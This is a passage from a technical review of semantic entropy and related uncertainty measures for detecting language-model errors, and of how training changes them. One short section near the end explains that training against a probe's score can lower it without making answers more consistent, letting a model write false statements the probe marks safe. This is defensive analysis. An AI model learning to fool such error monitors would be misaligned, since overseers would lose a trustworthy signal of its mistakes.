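*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan et al., 2025) proposes a different fix for cases where all the samples fall into one cluster. The method clusters the samples as usual, then averages the negative logits of the tokens in each cluster. Logits are the scores that a model converts to token probabilities. A low average is meant to indicate that the model has seen enough relevant training data. The researchers argue that this measure captures epistemic uncertainty and that semantic entropy misses it.

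Semantic Energy was tested with Qwen3 8B and Baidu's ERNIE 21B on TriviaQA and Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Even when all of a model's sampled answers to a question fell into a single cluster, they were often wrong, as happened 44% of the time for Qwen on the Chinese questions. Semantic entropy gives all such questions the same score, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5, while Semantic Energy's was between 0.589 and 0.667. Over all questions, Semantic Energy's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than semantic entropy's.

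This shows that logits contain some information about errors, but not that they measure missing knowledge. A token's logit *z* and its probability *p* are related by

−z = −ln p − ln Z,

where *Z* is the sum of *e* to the power of each token's logit. The energy therefore includes the ordinary log-probability. Pawar and colleagues found that token probabilities also help with single clusters, so the whole gain could come from the first term. Ma and colleagues compared their method only with semantic entropy. The missing test is a comparison with the average of −ln *p* on the same questions.

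The second term is also poorly constrained. In the earlier example, "cat", "ball" and "car" had logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Adding 10 to all three changes the energy of "cat" from −2 to −12 but leaves every probability, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. Ma and colleagues concede in their conclusion that logits are not strictly energies, because the usual loss doesn't fix their scale. Strictly, the loss doesn't fix a constant added to all the logits, but it does constrain their scale, since multiplying them would change the probabilities. Logits may still tend to be larger for familiar inputs because of how developers initialise and regularise networks. To test the claim about knowledge, researchers would need to check whether the energy falls when a model trains on the relevant facts.

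### When the grouping is wrong

Semantic entropy is too low when the system groups together answers that differ in meaning, as with the financial summaries, and too high when it separates answers that agree. For example, ten answers that all mean Paris have an entropy of 0.61 nats instead of 0 if the system puts seven in one cluster and three in another.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that the comparison between answers limits these methods more than the formula applied afterwards. (Hoche and Franchi also worked on the semantic Gaussian process described earlier.) They tested the usual comparison tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers:

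| Tool | Pairs tested | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings | Contradictory answers that differ only in the key fact | 0.91 |
| The language model's hidden states | Contradictory answers that end in the same words | 0.87 |
| Entailment classifier | Right answers of very different lengths | 0.29 |
| Entailment classifier | A full sentence and the bare name it contains | 0.27 |

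The first two values should be low and the last two high. Embeddings respond mostly to a shared topic, and hidden states mostly to shared recent words. Entailment fails for a different reason. It is directional, so a long answer can entail a short one that doesn't entail every detail of the long one.

What the system needs to know is whether two answers give the same fact in reply to the question. Hoche and colleagues call this factual equivalence, and they trained an encoder to recognise it in three steps:

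1. Llama 3.1 8B answered each training question several times, and a larger model marked the answers right or wrong.
2. The researchers treated two right answers to a question as equivalent, and a right and a wrong answer as different.
3. The encoder read each answer together with its question and learned to make equivalent pairs more similar than different pairs by a margin of at least 0.2.

Using wrong answers to the same question matters because they share its topic, which forces the encoder to attend to the fact itself. The eigenvalue-based method had an average AUROC of 0.759 with these answers and 0.705 with answers taken from other questions.

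### Graded similarity

Even a good comparison loses information if the system must then decide that two answers either match or don't. Kernel language entropy keeps the degrees of similarity. It treats the answers as points in a network, with similarities *W* as the strengths of the connections, and computes

K = exp(−tL), where L = D − W.

*D* is a diagonal matrix that holds each answer's total similarity to the others, and *t* controls how far similarity spreads through the network. The method divides *K* by the sum of its diagonal entries and takes the entropy of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues. With two answers and *t* = 1, the entropy is 0.69 nats if their similarity is 0, 0.58 if it is 0.5 and 0.37 if it is 1. Hard clustering could give only 0.69 or 0. Because the kernel-based entropy isn't zero even for identical answers, it is useful for ranking but needs its own threshold.

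Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) describe two other graded methods in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*. Semantic density weights the distances between answers by the answers' probabilities. Nearest-neighbour entropy combines all the pairwise similarities in a smooth formula like the one Umair and de Ruiter used for conversation. It therefore needs no clusters, and it is more robust on summaries and translations. Vipulanandan and colleagues warn that such methods are still sensitive to the choice of similarity measure.

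The results from Hoche and colleagues support that warning. They tested three text models and three models that also take images, each on three datasets, with 20 samples per question. The table gives the average AUROC:

| Method | Usual comparison | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, counting | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Semantic entropy, weighted | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.677 | 0.756 |
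| Entropy of embedding eigenvalues | 0.679 | 0.759 |

Switching from weighted semantic entropy to kernel language entropy raised AUROC by 0.067 when the answers were still compared by entailment. Keeping semantic entropy but comparing the answers with the encoder raised it by 0.116. The encoder is also faster because it processes each answer once instead of every pair. It took 0.03 seconds to compare the answers to one question, while the entailment comparison took 1.18 seconds.

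However, the standard entailment comparison did unusually badly in this study. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.577 with it and 0.840 with the new encoder. Phillips and colleagues averaged 0.826 on the same dataset with ordinary entailment and models of a similar size. Much of the improvement on TriviaQA may therefore be due to the weak baseline.

The encoder's training data also included no pairs of wrong answers marked as equivalent, so the encoder might group right answers more tightly than wrong ones. That would help it detect errors without making it a better judge of meaning. Hoche and colleagues respond with an example in which two ways of answering "Madrid" for the capital of France were about as similar (0.980) as two ways of answering "Paris" (0.975), but one example isn't enough to rule out the problem. Even if the encoder works as intended, a model that always answers "Madrid"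 will have a semantic entropy of zero.

### Questions with several right answers

Pawar and colleagues give the example of an AmbigQA question about the size of a criminal jury. Answers of 12, 15, 6 and 7 all count as right because jurisdictions differ. A model that gave each of these equally often would make no errors but would have a semantic entropy of 1.39 nats, the same as a model that chose equally among four wrong numbers. A system with a threshold of 1 nat would withhold both models' answers.

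Semantic entropy can still detect errors when questions are ambiguous. On AmbigQA, its AUROC was 0.62 to 0.71 for the three GPT models that Pawar and colleagues tested, higher than on most of their other datasets, but it did no better than guessing for Llama. Models apparently varied their answers more when they were wrong than when they were choosing among several right answers. The signal can disappear when almost any answer is acceptable, as in Gao and colleagues' tests on people's intentions.

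One proposed fix mathematically splits the spread of answers into a part due to ambiguity and a part due to missing knowledge. Pawar and colleagues tested such a method, spectral uncertainty. On AmbigQA, the part meant to capture missing knowledge had an AUROC within about 0.02 of ordinary semantic entropy's for every model. This isn't surprising, because the method had no extra information to separate the two causes when all the samples came from one prompt and one model.

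A system can get that information by making the question more specific. If it names a jurisdiction and the model's answers converge, the original spread came mainly from ambiguity. If the answers still vary, the model probably doesn't know the number. CLAIM used a similar comparison to choose clarifying questions, but the comparison requires another set of samples for each version of the question.

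Another fix is to score the answer the model gave instead of the question. CoCoA multiplies the negative log-probability of that answer by its average dissimilarity to the samples. A common answer to an ambiguous question can then get a lower uncertainty score than a rare one, even though semantic entropy is the same for both. CoCoA was the best method on AmbigQA for all four models, with AUROCs of about 0.65 to 0.74.

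### Answers that admit doubt

A test of error detection also depends on how it treats answers such as "I don't know". If five of ten samples are "I don't know" and the other five each name a different person, the entropy is 1.50 nats. If all ten are "I don't know", the entropy is zero. A gate that treats zero entropy as confidence would be wrong in the second case, but the mistake would be harmless because the user can already see from the answer not to rely on it.

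Kim and colleagues argue that many studies of hallucination mostly measure this kind of expressed uncertainty. They define a hallucination as an error that the model states with confidence. Of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it this way. The researchers also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one said researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own paper had.

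Kim and colleagues then tested 14 detection and correction methods, seven of which estimate uncertainty. Those seven gave their highest scores, averaging 0.61 out of 1, to questions that the model never got right and expressed doubt about in at least one variation. Errors that the model stated confidently under every variation averaged 0.54, and errors that some variation corrected averaged 0.43. When the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", the seven methods missed half of the persistent confident errors. Kim and colleagues call these persistent errors confabulations, which is almost the opposite of the term's meaning in work on semantic entropy, where a confabulation changes from one sample to the next.

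A detector can look better than it is when a test counts answers that admit doubt as errors alongside confident errors. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 for answers that admit doubt and 0.6 for confident errors has an overall AUROC of 0.75 if the two are equally common. Users mainly need protection from confident errors, and this detector is barely useful for catching them.

One of the 14 methods compares sampled answers, but none of them is semantic entropy, so the study doesn't show how much this problem affects the AUROCs reported for semantic entropy. It does suggest putting admissions of doubt in a separate category, as a simple precaution, before computing either the entropy or the AUROC.

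### Sampling settings

Semantic entropy depends on how the system draws the samples as well as on the model. The main settings are temperature and top-p, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. The table applies them to the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, assuming that one token decides the meaning:

| Temperature | Top-p | Probabilities after the settings | Semantic entropy (nats) |
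|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Off | 0.52, 0.33, 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Off | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | Off | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.50 |

Every row uses the same model, but a threshold of 0.7 nats would reject its answer in the first two rows and accept it in the others.

Changing the temperature can also change how well a detector ranks answers. Pawar and colleagues varied it for a classifier that combined semantic and token measures. On HotpotQA, AUROC rose from 0.634 at temperature 0.5 to 0.706 at 1.2, and the share of questions whose answers formed a single cluster fell from 89% to 79%. On AmbigQA, AUROC instead fell from 0.700 to 0.461. The researchers therefore recommend choosing the temperature, number of samples and threshold together for each use.

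The signal can depend on exactly how entropy is measured. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports that the average token entropy of models with up to a billion parameters was nearly zero whether they were right or wrong. In the main example, Qwen2.5 0.5B answered a multiple-choice question with "D" and a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits, or 1.33 nats. Mudgal concludes that the model's confidence was high for each token but low for its answer.

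The two measurements can't come from the same distribution over the letters. According to the paper, the tokens in such answers have probabilities above 0.999. At the temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.95 used for sampling, "D" would have been the only possible token in all five samples. Even without the top-p limit, the chance of drawing three or more other letters in five samples would be about one in 100 million.

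One possible explanation is that the entropy of zero describes a much shorter answer than the samples, which were probably long passages from which the program extracted a letter. Answering with the small model alone took between 2 and 120 tokens, but the full semantic method typically took about 640, which matches five samples at the limit of 128 tokens each. A model can be unsure how a passage will develop and still be nearly certain of the letter once it has written the passage. The paper doesn't give its prompts, so this is a guess.

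Extracting the letters may have caused further errors. On WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options gets half the questions right, Qwen's accuracy was 5 to 8% and Llama 1B's was zero. Models don't normally score so far below chance unless the extraction program misreads their answers. If that happened here, some of the measured disagreement may come from these misreadings.

Mudgal also used semantic entropy to decide when to pass a question to a larger model, which raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points on sets of 20 to 50 questions. Mudgal didn't compare this with always using the larger model, so it is hard to tell how much the entropy contributed. The entropy contributed nothing for Gemma 3 1B, because that model usually gave the same wrong answer in every sample.

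### What an internal estimator learns from these labels

A semantic entropy probe learns from labels computed in this way. With ten samples per question, some labels are wrong by chance. A large training set can average out much of this random error, but it can't correct labels that are wrong in the same direction every time.

Consistent errors are the most serious case. The training procedure gives them the same "low" label as facts the model knows, so a probe that predicted the labels perfectly would mark them as safe. In the example at the start of this section, that probe's AUROC could not exceed 0.70. If the entailment classifier tends to split long answers into separate clusters, the probe can learn to predict high entropy whenever a long answer is likely. If the samples were drawn at a temperature of 1, the probe will still predict the entropy at that temperature after a developer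 lowers the setting to 0.5.

A probe that predicts semantic entropy imperfectly could still do better than sampled semantic entropy on questions where all the sampled answers fall in one cluster. Sampled semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, but the probe's score varies with the hidden state. Simhi and colleagues found that probes can detect many of the errors a model makes with certainty, so hidden states contain at least some of the necessary information. However, they trained their probes on error labels. Entropy labels give a probe no reason to use that information, because errors made with certainty and known facts have the same label. Researchers could test whether a semantic entropy probe does better by measuring its AUROC on single-cluster questions alone.

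The labels are also the easiest part to fix, because they are needed only for training and can be produced with slower methods. The developer could sample answers to several wordings of each training question, compare the answers with an encoder trained for factual equivalence, and put ambiguous questions and admissions of doubt in separate categories. If the model gives the same wrong answer to every wording, the label would still be low.

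## What happens to the estimate when the model is trained?

Semantic entropy describes the answers of one version of a model, so further training can change both its value and how well it predicts errors. After pretraining on text, a model's answers tend to vary about as much as its accuracy warrants. Reinforcement learning tends to make the answers agree more than its accuracy warrants. Developers can also use semantic entropy as a training signal, or train a model to state the probability that it is right. Most of the evidence comes from sampled answers and stated confidence, and there is much less on whether a probe still works after the model changes.

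### Pretrained models are often calibrated over meanings

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the largest cluster's share of the samples as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that cluster matched the reference answer. A model is calibrated over meanings if this confidence matches its accuracy.

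They ran over 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pretrained models that answered immediately, in a few words or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

The usual next-token loss rewards calibration over meanings, although nobody trains these models for it explicitly. Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability to 0.6, and raising the others in proportion, would reduce the average loss by 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They then assume that pretraining finds such adjustments if they are easy to learn. For them to be easy to learn, the model must have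 some estimate of its own answer distribution before it writes the first token.

To test this, they trained small LoRA adapters to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. On GSM8K, this worked well for the better-calibrated models. A semantic entropy probe at the end of the prompt depends on much the same information, so it should work best where the model is already calibrated.

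Pretrained models were no longer well calibrated when they reasoned through mathematics problems before answering. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, even though far fewer than 100% of the samples gave it. Semantic entropy would overstate the risk of error there, at least for a system that samples several answers and takes the most common one.

### Why reinforcement learning narrows the answers

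Suppose the three meanings in the earlier example have chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being right, given everything the model has learned. The next-token loss is lowest if the model produces them in those proportions. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer instead favours always giving the first answer. This earns 0.60 on average, while answering in proportion earns 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46. The policy with the highest average reward therefore has a semantic entropy of zero, even though it is wrong 40% of the time.

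Many of the instruction-tuned models in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. Comparing three versions of Mistral 7B helps locate the cause. The pretrained version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version fine-tuned on example answers with the same loss as pretraining. A third version, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was much worse calibrated. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to a question's wording than the pretrained version, so samples from a single wording may miss more of the chat version's uncertainty.

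Further reinforcement learning on a model that is already instruction-tuned can improve its calibration on the training dataset and worsen it on others. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained three such models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, rewarding only correctness. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 19% to 31%, and its calibration error fell from 0.295 to 0.257. Its calibration error rose on all three datasets it had not trained on, for example from 0.119 to 0.169 on NQ-Open.

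These figures are not directly comparable with those from the pretrained models, because Yu and colleagues define confidence as e⁻ˢᴱ, where SE is the semantic entropy. When three answers have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this confidence is 0.41, but the leading answer has a 60% chance of being right if the shares are accurate.

### Rewarding agreement without correct answers

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses semantic entropy itself as the training signal, without using correct answers. The method, EMPO, samples several responses to a question and clusters them by final answer. Each response gets a reward equal to its cluster's share of the samples, and GRPO then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

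Suppose four of seven responses agree on a wrong answer, two are right and one gives a different wrong answer. Their rewards are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 respectively, and the average over the seven responses is 0.43. Training on this group makes the common wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. The average reward reaches its maximum of 1 whenever all the responses agree, so a model that answered "7" to every question would earn full reward.

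EMPO can still raise accuracy, because the most common answer is often right. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 60 of 100 questions, but a single sampled response is right only 45% of the time. If training makes the model always give that most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%. Semantic entropy is then zero on all 100 questions, so it can't distinguish the 40 errors from the correct answers, and its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5.

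The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models before and after training. MMLU-Pro is a harder set of exam questions than MMLU:

| Test | Model size | Before training | Before, with five examples in the prompt | EMPO | GRPO with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of five sets) | 1.5B | 28.1% | not given | 42.1% | 42.0% |
| | 7B | 30.7% | not given | 48.1% | 46.8% |
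| MMLU-Pro | 3B | 6.8% | 35.3% | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| | 7B | 32.1% | 46.8% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| | 14B | 32.7% | 51.4% | 58.8% | 59.6% |

EMPO nearly matches training with correct answers, but much of its gain on MMLU-Pro is possible without training. Putting five examples in the prompt improves the 3B model slightly more than EMPO does, and gives the other two models most of the improvement they get from EMPO. On mathematics, the untrained 7B model also catches up with the trained one when it gets enough attempts at each problem. Zhang, Wu and colleagues conclude that EMPO mainly makes the model choose solutions it could already produce.

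They acknowledge the risk of a confident wrong answer and skip questions with very high or very low semantic entropy. This limits how far the answers to one question can collapse into a single cluster, but it can't identify which cluster is right. The seven responses above have an entropy of 0.96 nats, about half the maximum, so this filter would probably keep the question.

Semantic entropy could also provide labels for teaching a model to abstain. A developer would sample ten answers to each question, then fine-tune the model to reply "I don't know" where entropy is high and to keep its usual answer elsewhere. Like EMPO, this method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and it would train the model to keep giving any wrong answer it repeats consistently. If the fine-tuning worked, entropy would also stop identifying difficult questions, because every sample for such a question would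 be "I don't know" and the entropy would be zero. A second round of labelling would then mark the question as safe to answer.

### Using semantic entropy to weight updates

SEED-GRPO keeps the reward for correct answers and uses semantic entropy to set how much the model learns from each question. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEED-GRPO*, start from each response's advantage *A*, which is its reward minus the group's average, and replace it with

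Â = A · f(α · SE / ln G).

*G* is the number of samples, so ln *G* is the largest possible entropy. The function *f* falls as entropy rises, so that training takes smaller steps on questions that may be beyond the model's ability.

With Qwen2.5-Math 7B and eight samples per question, the best weighted run averaged 56.6% on five mathematics tests. Dr. GRPO, the same training without the weighting, averaged 51.4%. Three weighted runs with eight samples averaged 54.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0. A weighted run with 16 samples per question reached 58.2%, but Dr. GRPO used only eight.

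The weighting may have had little to do with this gain. The default is a linear *f* with α = 0.02. If that means *f*(x) = 1 − x, the most uncertain question loses only 2% of its update. The best eight-sample run also trained for 928 steps, while Dr. GRPO trained for 400. After 384 steps with eight samples, SEED-GRPO scored 40.0% on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, compared with 43.3% for Dr. GRPO. On MATH, SEED-GRPO scored 81.4% and Dr. GRPO scored 80.0%.

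The entropy estimate also has a problem, because the paper prints the unweighted formula from 2023. That formula gives an entropy of 1.11 nats when eight samples are split seven to one between two meanings, but only 0.69 nats when they are split evenly, although the even split should have the higher entropy.

*Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that entropy is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from a group of responses. Two groups of eight responses that each split evenly between two answers have the same entropy. But if only one group includes the right answer, the model can learn only from that group, because its rewards differ. The other group's rewards are all equal, so GRPO makes no update. The weighting can also hinder learning when one response is right and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. Entropy is then at its maximum,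 so the method shrinks the update that would make the right answer more common.

Entropy also ignores how far apart the answers are. Zhang, Shi and colleagues therefore weight updates by the distances between the answers' embeddings and by the spread of the rewards. They compared the methods using Qwen2.5 1.5B on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories:

| Training | Accuracy on NarrativeQA |
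|---|---|
| GRPO with correct answers | 66.2% |
| The same, weighted by semantic entropy | 71.8% |
| The same, with their best alternative weighting | 73.8% |
| EMPO, without correct answers | 57.4% |

The results in their critique thus support entropy weighting more strongly than those in the original paper, although their alternative does better still. EMPO nearly matches GRPO on mathematics but does much worse than it here.

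### Making disagreement a sign of error

A reward for correctness alone gives every wrong response zero, whether or not the wrong responses agree, so nothing discourages a model from repeating one error. Yu and colleagues address this with a method called CSR. It adds a second reward, which for a right response is the share of the other responses that agree with it, and for a wrong response is the share that disagree. The weight on this second reward rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. For the seven responses in the earlier example, the rewards at the start of training would be:

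| Response | Correctness only | EMPO | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two right ones | 1 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| Each of the four that share a wrong answer | 0 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| The other wrong one | 0 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

CSR also needs the correctness reward. When the researchers trained Llama with the agreement reward alone, accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 examples, because a group of wrong answers that all differ from each other receives the maximum reward.

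The full method lowered calibration error considerably. These are averages over HotpotQA and three datasets the models had not trained on:

| Model | Calibration error before | After correctness-only training | After CSR | AUROC before | After correctness-only training | After CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
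| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

The improvement has a price on the training task, where Llama's accuracy was 27% with CSR and 31% with correctness-only training.

The AUROC figures partly reflect how correctness is scored. Yu and colleagues count a question as correct if at least half of its 16 samples are right, and they compute semantic entropy from the same samples. If at least eight samples share the right answer, the entropy can't exceed 1.73 nats, so any question above that value counts as an error. This affects all the columns, but it makes the absolute values look better than they would for a single answer given to a user.

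Two related methods reward a fall in token entropy during reasoning. *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for each drop, and *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rewards traces in which entropy falls early and stays low. Both give this reward only when the final answer is right, so a confident wrong trace doesn't receive it. The signal is useful only over a whole trace. In *InfoDensity*, the change in entropy at a single step separated correct steps from incorrect ones with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.53.

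Rewarding the pattern may make it less informative. A model can't predict with certainty which of its attempts will succeed, so it may learn to lower its token entropy in all of them. Wrong traces would then look more like right ones.

### Training a model to state a probability

Instead of deriving confidence from sampled answers, a developer can train the model to state its probability of being right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons, gives an answer and then writes a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The method, RLCR, uses the reward

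R = a − (q − a)²,

where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, an example of a proper scoring rule, which is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one.

Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right. If the model reports 0.3, its expected loss is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If it reports 1, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0² + 0.7 × 1² = 0.70. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the model reports *q*, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², so the loss grows with the square of the difference between the reported chance and the true one.

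The reward must also not favor bad answers just because their failure is easy to predict. If the model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it can favor such bad answers. With an honest report of 0.3, the expected reward is 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7, or −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0. The deliberately wrong answer is the better choice whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

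Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with supporting passages, some of which lacked the relevant information. They also tested it on six other datasets:

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
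| The same, with a linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
| The same, with a second model as classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration errors after correctness-only training are almost exactly what a model would get by always claiming 100% confidence, which is one minus its accuracy (1 − 0.630 = 0.37 and 1 − 0.539 = 0.46). The pretrained model's error of 0.53 is for the confidence number it writes, while the finding that pretrained models are calibrated over meanings is about how often their samples agree, so both can be true.

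After RLCR training, the model's stated probabilities closely match its accuracy on average on the training task. They separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69. On unfamiliar datasets, the model's probabilities for mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1.

The stated probability may also depend on how the model reached its answer. Damani and colleagues found that the probability usually varied little when the model reassessed one fixed solution several times. Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with RLCR and found that the stated probability varied widely between separate responses that gave the same answer.

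Training of this kind also makes stated confidence diverge from semantic entropy. The policy with the highest reward always gives the most likely answer and outputs its true probability of being right. On a hard question, that probability might be 0.3, but semantic entropy would be zero because the answer never varies. A gate for such a model should use the stated probability, after checking its calibration on questions with known answers.

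### Does a probe survive further training?

A semantic entropy probe is trained on answers sampled from one version of the model. Suppose that version's answers to a question had shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, matching their chances of being correct, and reinforcement learning then makes the model always give the first. If the hidden state at the end of the prompt has hardly changed, the old probe still predicts high entropy. The new model's answers have zero entropy, but the old estimate may be more useful as a warning, because the first answer still has a 40% chance of being wrong. A developer could test this by training one probe on samples from before reinforcement learning and another on samples from after it, then comparing how well they detect the final model's errors.

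Training may also change which directions in the hidden states encode the information. G. and Lindsey averaged Llama 3.1 70B's hidden states at different levels of token entropy, and compared the pretrained model reading web text with the instruction-tuned model writing its own replies. The directions that tracked entropy in the two cases were nearly perpendicular in all 80 layers, so a linear probe fitted to one would probably fail on the other.

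However, training is not the main reason for this difference. The directions differed almost as much within the instruction-tuned model alone when the researchers replaced its replies in a conversation with another model's. A developer should therefore fit a probe on text from the model that will be writing, and test it separately on documents and other models' output. This evidence concerns token entropy, and nobody has shown that semantic entropy behaves the same way.

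Using a probe's score as a training target is riskier. The score depends on the hidden state *h* only through w·h. Training can lower it by making the model's answers agree, or by shifting *h* slightly against *w* while the answers stay as varied as before. Reducing a score from 0.9 to 0.1 requires w·h to fall by only 4.4, and *w* is a single direction among thousands. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the new text prevents this shift, because training doesn't change the copy. The model could still learn to write false statements that the probe scores as safe.

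Optimising against an estimate doesn't always ruin it. In the work on Gemma 3 12B described earlier, training with probe scores as rewards reduced false claims, as measured by a separate grading model. Yu and colleagues tested CSR with four estimators not used in training, and it did better than both comparison models on 23 of 24 averages. Both results come from measures outside the reward, and any such training needs that check.

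Refitting the probe after training is necessary but may not be enough. Damani and colleagues fitted their linear probe after reinforcement learning had finished, and its calibration error was 0.10 on HotpotQA but 0.38 on the other datasets. The developer therefore also has to test the new probe on unfamiliar questions with known answers.
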